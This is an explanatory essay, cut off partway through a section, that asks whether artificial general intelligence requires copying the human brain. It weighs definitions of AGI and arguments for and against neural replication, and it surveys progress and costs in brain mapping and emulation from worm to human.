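# Does Artificial General Intelligence Require Copying the Brain, and Is the Brain a Useful Baseline for It?

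## What would it mean to replicate a brain, and what counts as general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of cognitive work that people do, not just play one game or recognise one kind of image. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, so researchers have long looked to the human brain for hints about how to build AGI, how much computing it will take, and when it might arrive. Some hold that a machine must copy the brain's neurons to match its abilities. Others think copying is unnecessary but use the brain to estimate how much computing AGI will need, or as a source of ideas. Arguments about AGI often conflate these positions, although a person can accept one and reject the rest. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary from neuroscience and machine learning.

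### Neurons, real and artificial

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. It gathers input along branching fibres, and when the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down an output fibre called the axon. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger stimulus usually produces more of them, not bigger ones. At the end of the axon, the pulse reaches synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, many with thousands of synapses each.

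Synapses change with use, a property neuroscientists call plasticity. In Donald Hebb's classic account, when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so (described in Shankar, Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey of neuroscience and AI). Most theories of how brains learn start from such changes.

The artificial neuron keeps very little of this. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced the cell to a logical switch that is either on or off. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt added adjustable numbers, or weights, as stand-ins for the strength of synapses, and Overmann, in *Creating Intelligence* (2026), draws a direct line from that proposal to current language models. In its modern form the unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function:

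y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset, and f often keeps the total if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. With inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and an offset of 1, the total is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. A network consists of many such units arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

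Training means finding good weights. The network starts with random weights and produces an output for an example, such as a guess at the next word in a sentence. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the guess is. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over an enormous number of examples. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the system, whereas a brain's synapses keep changing. Researchers still debate whether anything in the brain does the job of backpropagation.

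### How much of a brain to copy

Copying a brain could mean several things, because neuroscientists describe brains at many scales. A very fine-grained copy would track molecules, such as the location and state of proteins in each cell. A coarser copy would divide each neuron into segments, called compartments, and calculate the voltages and ion currents in each. A point neuron is coarser still. It ignores the cell's shape, adds up incoming signals, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. If modellers connect point neurons according to a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons down to single synapses, they keep the brain's wiring but hardly any of its chemistry. Even coarser copies don't model neurons at all. A programmer might reproduce only the brain's procedures, such as how it retrieves a memory from a fragment, in whatever code is convenient, or might match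 only its behaviour, using any method that works.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out a finer scale of eleven levels, from abstract modules (1) down to quantum interactions (11). An older scheme, from the neuroscientist David Marr, separates three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why (the computational level), what procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and what material it runs on (the implementation level). For example, that 17 and 25 make 42 belongs to the computational level. Adding in columns and counting upwards are different algorithms for reaching 42. An electronic chip and a clerk with a pencil can both add in columns, and they then differ only at the implementation level.

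| What the modeller copies | What the copy keeps | Sandberg and Bostrom's levels | Marr's level, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Proteins, their states and positions | 7 to 11 | Implementation |
| Multi-compartment neurons | Voltages, ion channels and some chemistry in each part of a cell | 5 and 6 | Implementation |
| Point neurons plus connectome | Spikes and the real wiring | 4 | Implementation, much simplified |
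| Algorithms | The brain's procedures, without its individual cells | 1 to 3 | Algorithmic |
| Behaviour alone | The relation between inputs and outputs | Not on their ladder | Computational |

Marr's scheme was a guide to explaining brains, which is more demanding than engineering. A University of Basel teaching text, *BLUEPRINTS OF THE MIND*, holds that a theory of a mental process is incomplete unless it covers all three levels. Someone who only wants a machine that adds can pick any algorithm and any material that will run it. But the levels constrain one another. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, which presents an early version of the scheme with four levels, Marr and Poggio called the levels "nearly independent" but noted that the choice of algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as on the problem. A procedure that suits slow, noisy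 cells working in parallel may therefore be a poor choice for a fast digital chip.

A molecular copy of the brain needs relatively little understanding of how the brain thinks, but an immense amount of data and computing. A copy of the brain's algorithms would need far less computing, but nobody knows what those algorithms are. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants thought a working copy would need the detail of levels 4 to 6 on the ladder. Two thought more abstract models might do, and two thought early attempts might need level 8 or 9. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists which biological details matter as a central, unresolved question.

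Whether a simplified copy of a brain could behave like the original depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program that imitates an old computer can ignore the currents in the old machine's circuits, because its logic does not depend on their fine detail. Turbulent fluids can't be simplified this way, because small eddies alter large ones. If the brain is like the computer, a modeller can leave out everything below some intermediate level and lose nothing that matters, but if it is like the fluid, no simplified copy will behave as the original does for long.

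### Emulation and simulation

In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their formal version, a system has a state x that changes according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs and starting state lead to the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Applied strictly, this definition is too demanding for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system the smallest initial difference makes the copy diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a copy that stays within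 the range of what the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, because many different mechanisms could have produced the same pages.

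The example shows why a simulation can fail as a copy of a particular person, but the diary model could still reason well. A machine can be generally intelligent without being a copy of anyone. Sandberg and Bostrom list reproducing one individual's memories and skills as a separate success criterion from reproducing the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Only the second has much to do with AGI.

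Whole brain emulation is the attempt to emulate an entire brain in software. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons, a standard that researchers have begun to approach only in very small animals. An ordinary artificial neural network sits at or near the simulation end of their scales because it has one type of unit and does not really model time. It is called a "neural network" because of where the idea came from, and the name implies very little about how closely it resembles a brain.

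### What counts as general intelligence

How much of this bears on AGI depends on the definition. Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, required systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and to do the work of a human mind. Taken literally, that excludes a program that does everything a person can but is simpler than the brain. In *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed defining the term by capabilities instead of processes. They pointed to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which performs well without learning in a human-like way. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) follow the same principle in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, citing Marr. Their tests cover ten cognitive faculties and measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how.

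Definitions of AGI based on capabilities can still set quite different targets. In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term for AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured by ten equally weighted groups of abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, excluding physical skill. François Chollet's definition, cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), emphasizes learning. Under his definition, an AGI can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems it was neither designed nor trained to solve.

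These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check whether several kinds of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. A definition based on task performance supported the claim, while definitions based on psychometric profile and learning efficiency did not. Economic definitions gave no answer without data on whether AI was replacing labour. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so the individual results are open to dispute, but the definitions do disagree.

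In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in the spirit of Chollet's definition, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

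Whether AGI needs neurons is a question of fact if AGI is defined by performance. But if the definition includes brain-like complexity, AGI requires something brain-like by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning makes the brain more relevant, since people learn a great deal from little experience, but it does not prescribe a mechanism. It makes sense to judge AGI by performance across the broad range of human cognitive work, including efficient learning.

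People are still the standard of comparison, and some researchers object to that. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful sense. This objection is fair if "general" means able to do anything at all, but it does little to weaken a definition that requires only the range of abilities people actually have. Researchers can also compare a machine's test scores with people's without having to compare its parts with theirs.

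### Four claims about brains and AGI

With the terms in place, the familiar argument that "AGI needs a brain" separates into four claims:

- (a) Replication is necessary. No machine will reach general intelligence unless it reproduces a brain's neurons, connections and activity closely enough to work for the same internal reasons.
- (b) Replication would be sufficient. A good enough copy of a human brain would be generally intelligent.
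- (c) The brain's resources bound the cost or date of AGI. A machine will need roughly the computing that a brain uses, or that a brain's development took, so AGI should arrive at about the time such computing becomes affordable.
- (d) The brain is a good design guide. Engineers who borrow from it will reach AGI sooner, or build it better, than those who do not.

Claim (b) supports the others less than it seems to. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a team could emulate a brain from a complete list of its parts and the rules for how they interact, with only a modest understanding of why it works. They add that the team would need some functional understanding in practice, if only to know which data to collect. Such a project could succeed and still teach engineers few reusable principles, in which case it would not strengthen (d). Overmann holds (d) without (a). He recommends biological plausibility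 as an engineering strategy, mainly for energy efficiency and continuous learning, but thinks that replicating cellular detail is not enough and that future machines may diverge from biology.

Multiplication, a simpler ability than general intelligence, shows that one of these claims can be true while the others are false. A faithful copy of an accountant's brain could multiply two seven-digit numbers, slowly and with occasional mistakes, because the accountant can, so (b) is true for multiplication. A pocket calculator can do it without neurons, so (a) is false. The calculator uses a minute fraction of the brain's computing, and shops sold mechanical calculators long before anyone could build a computer to rival a brain, so (c) is wrong about both the computing needed and the date. The calculator's designers needed arithmetic and electronics, and neuroscience would not have helped them,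 so (d) is false too. This doesn't prove that general intelligence is like multiplication, but anyone who argues from (b) to one of the other claims needs a further reason.

The calculator example does not refute a weaker form of claim (c), which says that AGI should need no more computing than a brain does, and may need much less. This weaker claim would be false if even the most efficient program able to match a brain needed far more computing than the brain itself. That could happen if digital hardware had to imitate, step by step, processes that occur naturally in living cells.

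## Is there a sound argument that general intelligence requires copying neurons?

Hardly anyone defends the strictest form of this claim. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* argues that AI researchers should not ignore biology, but accepts that no serious AI scientist wants a literal silicon copy of the human brain. Less direct versions are common. Some people infer that copying is necessary because brains are the only generally intelligent systems anyone has seen, and others because it is hard to work out what a brain does without tracing its circuits. The conclusion of the most elaborate argument is that nobody can build AGI at all. People have also long suspected that living tissue can do something silicon cannot. To succeed, any of these arguments has to rule out every other design, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

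### The only known example

The simplest argument has two premises and a cautious conclusion:

1. The human brain is the only known system with general intelligence.
2. Nobody knows which of its details that intelligence depends on.
3. Therefore a machine may have to reproduce all of them, down to the molecules.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) includes an imaginary debate between the roboticist Hans Moravec and a character named Chris Humbali. Humbali suggests that a computer can perhaps be generally intelligent only by simulating the brain down to its individual neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. A bystander objects that nobody would really argue this way, and two other characters shout that people would.

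Yudkowsky replies through a character with his own first name. He accepts that uploading a particular person might require simulating neurotransmitters in detail, because there might be no easier way to get the right result. But general intelligence would require that detail only if every one of those chemical flows were useful and no simpler design could work without them. The brain would then have to be close to the most efficient general intelligence possible, which he finds very hard to believe of something that evolved so recently. He would be much less surprised to learn that Moravec had underrated long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of synapses after use) and the changes in protein production that go with it. Researchers do sometimes discover that a mechanism they left out of a model matters a great deal.

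When Humbali demands to know how he tells the two possibilities apart, he appeals to his experience of being wrong. This won't persuade anyone who lacks that experience, but there is a simpler objection to Humbali's argument, which is that a single example of intelligence cannot show which of its features are necessary. The brain is also warm, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on glucose, and nobody lists these as requirements for AGI. Anyone who singles out neurons or their molecules needs a reason to think that intelligence depends on them, and the absence of other examples doesn't provide one.

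There is even some evidence against the need to copy neurons at the molecular scale. Molecules in a living brain jostle at random and cells constantly replace their proteins, yet people keep their skills for decades, so intelligence must persist through a good deal of molecular variation. Copying would still be unnecessary if slow changes inside the cell turned out to matter, a surprise that Yudkowsky finds plausible. A modeller could add a slowly changing variable to each synapse, which would take some extra computation, and still leave out the molecules.

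### Koene's case for starting from the circuits

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, raised a more practical worry in *AGI and Neuroscience* (2011). He warned that models of the mind from cognitive science are a limited guide to the components that general intelligence needs. A detailed map of the brain's circuits might reveal functions and interactions that those models leave out.

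His technical argument concerns system identification, the engineering practice of working out a system's rule from records of its inputs and outputs. One standard tool is the Volterra series, which expresses the output y as a sum of increasingly complicated terms:

y = h₀ + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The x's are recent input values, and the h's are coefficients that the engineer must estimate from data. The single sum weights each input separately, the double sum weights pairs of inputs, and so on. If 100 past values matter, the single sum has 100 coefficients, the double sum 10,000 and the triple sum a million. A brain has millions of input fibres and a memory that reaches back decades, so Koene (2012), in *Toward Tractable AGI*, rules out treating the whole brain as one black box. He would divide it into many small boxes, such as single neurons or segments of neurons, trace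 the connections between them under electron microscopes, and use recordings of each box's activity to work out how it turns inputs into outputs.

As an argument for necessity, this would run:

1. To reproduce the brain's intelligence, engineers must know what functions its parts perform.
2. Neither behaviour nor psychological theory reveals those functions.
3. Small pieces of circuit are simple enough to identify.
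4. Therefore engineers must copy the brain piece by piece, from the bottom up.

The claim that outside observation reveals too little has some support. In a 2017 study that Koene cites, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. Although they could record every transistor, the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information. The simulation still ran the games, so a low-level copy can work even when analysis of it fails. But a programmer could rewrite the same games for a modern computer without copying any transistors.

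Koene's conclusion likewise applies only to engineers who set out to reproduce the brain's own intelligence, as he accepts. In the 2012 paper, he granted that elegant mathematical routes to AGI may exist but doubted that they are practical, because they may need far too much computing, whereas the brain contains shortcuts suited to the natural environment. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), published as *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he agreed that mental functions can run on different physical materials and thought it unlikely that anyone would have to map every protein or molecule in a brain. He stressed that he was only guessing, but he expected an emulation to work mostly at one level of detail, with finer detail in places.

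The proof of principle that Koene cites most often counts against the need to copy cells in detail. Theodore Berger's laboratory designed a chip to replace damaged tissue in the hippocampus, a region crucial for forming memories. The chip receives spikes from an area called CA3 and uses a fitted Volterra model to deliver suitable spikes to the next area, CA1. It reproduces the relation between the two sets of spikes without copying the cellular machinery that normally produces it.

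In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) makes a case for emulation that depends on how AI progresses. He starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) to grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the decade, then much more slowly after the early 2030s. By then, Aschenbrenner thought, computing clusters would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, about as much as anyone could afford, and the easiest gains from specialised chips and better algorithms would be used up. Koene reasons that if AGI has not arrived by that point, further growth in scale will not be worth the money, and the missing insights "may very well have to come from the human brain". He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because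 he wants researchers to see how the brain's different algorithms work together and to follow a single thought through real circuits from beginning to end.

This is a reasonable case for funding some emulation research as insurance, but it does not show that emulation is necessary. The missing insights might come from mathematics or from trial and error with other designs. Even if they came from the brain, engineers could use its algorithms without copying its neurons.

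In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AGI and its safety, imagines two kinds of source code for a human mind. One is an enormous list of numbered neurons, with the properties and connections of each. The other resembles a complicated machine-learning program, with learning algorithms that a person can read and huge files of numbers that store what one individual has learned. An AGI would need learning algorithms of some kind, but it could fill the files from its own experience.

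Byrnes argues from genetics that the readable part is fairly small. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these must specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. He infers that the brain's algorithm has at most hundreds to low thousands of distinct functional components. Genes cannot list the connections of 86 billion neurons one by one, so they must encode rules for growth and learning. The gene count is a loose measure, since genes act in combination. A compact set of rules can also be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one.

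A separate dispute concerns how uniform the brain's learning rules are. In the discussion of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one side cites as evidence of uniformity experiments in which researchers rerouted visual signals to ferrets' auditory cortex, which learned to process them. It also cites blind people whose visual regions learn to process echoes. The other side points out that specialised regions appear in much the same places across people and species. Byrnes's argument does not depend on who is right, because he already allows for many specialised components.

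Byrnes also doubts that copying the brain from the bottom up is practical without understanding how it works. During suckling, certain cells in a mother's hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes. Researchers took decades to build a model that reproduced those pulses from the properties of individual cells, partly because the cells release oxytocin from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Yet the pulses can be described in one sentence, and an engineer who needed them could program a timer. The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about copying. He expects a cell's signals to be largely separate from the rest of its chemistry, so that modellers can reproduce the signals of each type of cell and connect the results. If Hanson is right, emulation is easier than Byrnes thinks, but that doesn't show that general intelligence requires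 it.

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes predicts that people working towards an emulation would learn enough about the brain's learning algorithms to build a different kind of AGI first. He explains in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that this AGI would share the brain's high-level algorithms and data structures but not its spiking neurons. Extracting those algorithms may be harder than he expects. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that "reverse engineering" refers to two incompatible methods, one for substances and one for computers, and that researchers cannot safely reason from one to the other. Their objection is much less of a problem for engineers who develop their own algorithms.

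### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use a necessity claim to reach a far more drastic conclusion. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* is an argument that AGI is impossible. In the reconstruction by Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
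3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

"Complex" here is a technical term for systems in which averages over space and time lose essential information and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning fails for such systems too, because it needs a stable source of representative samples, and they hold that human language does not provide one.

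Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, mainly disputes the claim that only emulation will do. He argues that AGI needs to be functionally equivalent to a human mind, which means that it achieves the same results by whatever procedure works. As his colleague Stuart Shapiro pointed out to him, human intelligence covers a range, so a machine only has to fall within that range, not match one person's results exactly. Rapaport also points out that Landgrebe and Smith move from "brain" to "neurocognitive system" to "intelligence" as if these were the same thing, when the question in dispute is whether intelligence needs a biological brain.

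Rapaport finds the claim about mathematics equally weak. "Nobody can model complex systems" might mean that no known method works, or that no possible method could. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger meaning. They compare their result to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no comparable proof. Their evidence is that current methods fail and that physicists including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport adds that the specialists they cite on complex systems, Thurner and colleagues, describe such systems as algorithmic.

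Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model must fail, because its errors grow exponentially. That would be a serious obstacle to predicting what a particular brain will do next, but it matters much less for building a machine with the same abilities. A weather model's forecasts diverge from the actual weather within a few weeks, but the weather it simulates remains realistic. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis called the brain impossible to compute because its important features arise from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. Koene made a similar point in reply, telling Muehlhauser that digital audio captures what listeners care about without infinite precision. He also sees signs that brains suppress their own unpredictability, for instance by using redundant groups of neurons to carry the same signal.

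People also build things that they cannot model exactly. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines and computers among the systems that resist full mathematical analysis, but Rapaport remarks that engineers built both anyway. Similarly, developers of neural networks set up a training process that sets the weights, without writing equations that predict a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now converse on almost any subject, which counts heavily against that view, even though their replies are sometimes poor.

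The impossibility proof therefore fails, mainly because it doesn't establish that AGI must be an emulation. Its failure doesn't prove that AGI is possible. Rapaport considers it an open question how much of cognition a computer can carry out, though he has found no argument for a limit convincing.

### Does the material matter?

Another group of arguments starts from what brains are made of. Their shared premises are that general intelligence requires some biological or physical property of brains, and that a program on an ordinary computer lacks it. The arguments differ on what this property is, and most are about consciousness rather than competence.

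The best-known argument is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers so good that they take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that the man does not understand Chinese, and that a computer would not understand it merely by running a program. He thought real understanding came from the causal powers of the brain's biology.

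Critics dispute the conclusion, often by arguing that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. This dispute hardly matters for AGI, because the thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. A reader who agrees with Searle completely can still expect a program to pass every test of performance. Searle also did not restrict thinking to neurons. He called human bodies and brains machines, in a line that Rapaport quotes, and he left open the possibility that a different material with the same causal powers could think.

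More recent defenders of this kind of view, who call themselves biological naturalists, also write chiefly about consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive, on metabolism and on the body's constant self-regulation, but he treats intelligence as a separate matter. An argument about AGI would need the further premise that some cognitive task is impossible for any system that isn't conscious or alive. Landgrebe and Smith come close to supplying one when they argue that machines are not alive and that engineers cannot recreate life. Rapaport answers that a copy of an information process can be a real instance of that process, as when a simulated addition produces an actual sum, even though a simulated storm produces no actual rain.

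Roger Penrose, by contrast, made an argument about competence. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he relied on a theorem by Kurt Gödel: any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. The argument goes:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning amounts to running some program.
2. By Gödel's method, the mathematician can construct a statement that this program cannot prove.
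3. The mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true.
4. Therefore the mathematician's reasoning does not amount to running that program, or any other.

The problem with Penrose's argument is its claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel's theorem guarantees this only if the program is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Mathematicians make mistakes, and none of them can establish that their own reasoning is free of contradictions. They can prove that *if* the program is consistent, the statement is true, but an ordinary formal system for arithmetic can prove that too. Penrose's argument also does not identify any theorem that a person could prove and no program could, because a stronger program can always prove the statement that a weaker one could not.

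Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that thought depends on physics that no computer can calculate, and that this physics occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. No experiment has shown that neurons work this way. Even if they do, a device without neurons would meet the requirement if it used the same physics.

Arguments of this kind are now often used only against current neural networks. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) uses the Chinese room and Gödel to argue that these networks cannot become AGI at any scale because they lack the structure that genuine understanding requires. If Bui is right, AGI needs a different architecture, but that architecture need not copy the brain.

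### What follows from multiple realizability and universal computation

The case that general intelligence does not require copying neurons needs more than the failure of these arguments. It rests on two ideas, one from philosophy and one from the theory of computing.

Multiple realizability, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1960s, is the thesis that physically different systems can have the same mental state or perform the same mental function. For example, a clerk and a chip can both add. Muehlhauser's interview with Koene contains modest evidence that the thesis applies to the mind. After some kinds of brain damage, patients recover a lost ability because another part of the brain learns to perform it. The ability did not depend on the original cells, but the part that takes over is also made of neurons, and Koene notes that not every function recovers this way.

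In 1936 Turing described a machine that can carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind can, given the right program and enough time and memory. If the brain obeys physical laws, and a computer can calculate their effects as precisely as the brain's abilities require, then some program would match a human's performance. The assumption that a computer can calculate these effects is empirical. Penrose denied it, but no known process in the brain contradicts it.

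By itself, this argument guarantees only that a program emulating a brain exists. It shows that living cells are unnecessary, but perhaps their organisation must still be copied. To argue against this requirement too, one can point out that very different programs can produce the same outputs. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine with an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation so far. The machine contains nothing that resembles a neuron. Because it looks up the whole conversation each time, it behaves as if it learned from what people told it earlier.

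Nobody could build the table, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible texts of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table proves that intelligent performance over a limited period does not logically require copying neurons, but it does not prove that a practical alternative exists.

Even practical procedures for the same task can require very different amounts of computation. To sort a million items, a simple method that compares every pair needs about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs about 20 million. Both methods work, and someone who had only a proof that sorting is possible could not know from it which one they would discover. Speed also matters, because a program that took a century to answer each question would not match human performance in any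 useful sense.

Someone who thinks AGI requires copying neurons could therefore make a weaker, practical claim, that any program efficient enough to run and broad enough to count as AGI would have to work like a network of biological neurons. This claim is at least coherent, and universal computation does not refute it. But it would need evidence about the resources all the alternatives require, and neither Koene nor Landgrebe and Smith provide any.

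## How close is anyone to copying a brain?

Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, including *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly 300 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring maps for the worm and the adult fruit fly, and models built from those maps reproduce a few behaviours. Most of these models cannot learn, and nobody has shown that any of them works internally the way the animal's brain does. Even optimists think emulating a human brain is decades away.

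### From living tissue to a working model

The work starts with a living animal, because researchers need to record what its neurons do. One method, calcium imaging, makes active neurons glow under a microscope. It can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, and a neuron can fire several spikes between pictures. Electrodes time each spike to the millisecond but reach a few thousand cells at most. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any brain's neurons at once. The best coverage so far, in recordings that can't distinguish single spikes, is about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm, typically for minutes or hours.

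Next, researchers map the wiring, which destroys the brain. They preserve the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes (proofreading). The images show the shapes of cells but little of the chemistry that helps determine how strong a connection is, such as which receptors are at a synapse. Images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain more than 2,000 times that, although new compression methods can shrink such files up to 128-fold.

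Finally, modellers write equations for the neurons, set the parameters and connect the model to a body, usually a simulated one. They rarely have a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal. Even when they do, many different parameter values can fit the same recordings, so they also need experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure what changes elsewhere.

Zanichelli and colleagues are more hopeful about mapping brains than about recording their activity. Researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue, but physical constraints will probably prevent anyone from recording a whole mammalian brain cell by cell for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore need a way to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, and no reliable method exists. They propose to develop one in small animals, where researchers can measure all three.

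### Progress and costs, from worm to human

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with maps and models from 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, from several individuals | Crawled towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Reproduced some eye control and swimming responses |
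| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain, over 160,000 with the nerve cord | Complete for both sexes | Predicted feeding and grooming circuits, found odour sources |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Simulated pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Run at full neuron count with guessed wiring |

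The worm is the best evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough to copy a brain. John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand. In 2023 another team activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that worm simulations still leave out. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and reproduces the way a real worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, but not the rest of its behaviour.

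Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch activity in most of the brain and then map the same brain's wiring. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a preliminary dataset of this kind. A fully proofread zebrafish map is in progress.

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. In 2025 dollars, the cost per reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But even at $100 a neuron, a map of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a map of a human brain $8.6 trillion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, plus $200 million to $300 million for imaging.

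Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that mapping a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million. The estimate relies on three advances. Expansion microscopy swells tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show fine connections. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour, making it easier to trace, and Google's PATHFINDER software automates much of the tracing and correction. The estimate works out at about $1.40 a neuron, a price nobody has yet achieved across a whole brain. By simple scaling, a human map would cost about $120 billion if the cost rose with the number of neurons, or nearly $300 billion if it rose with the volume of tissue.

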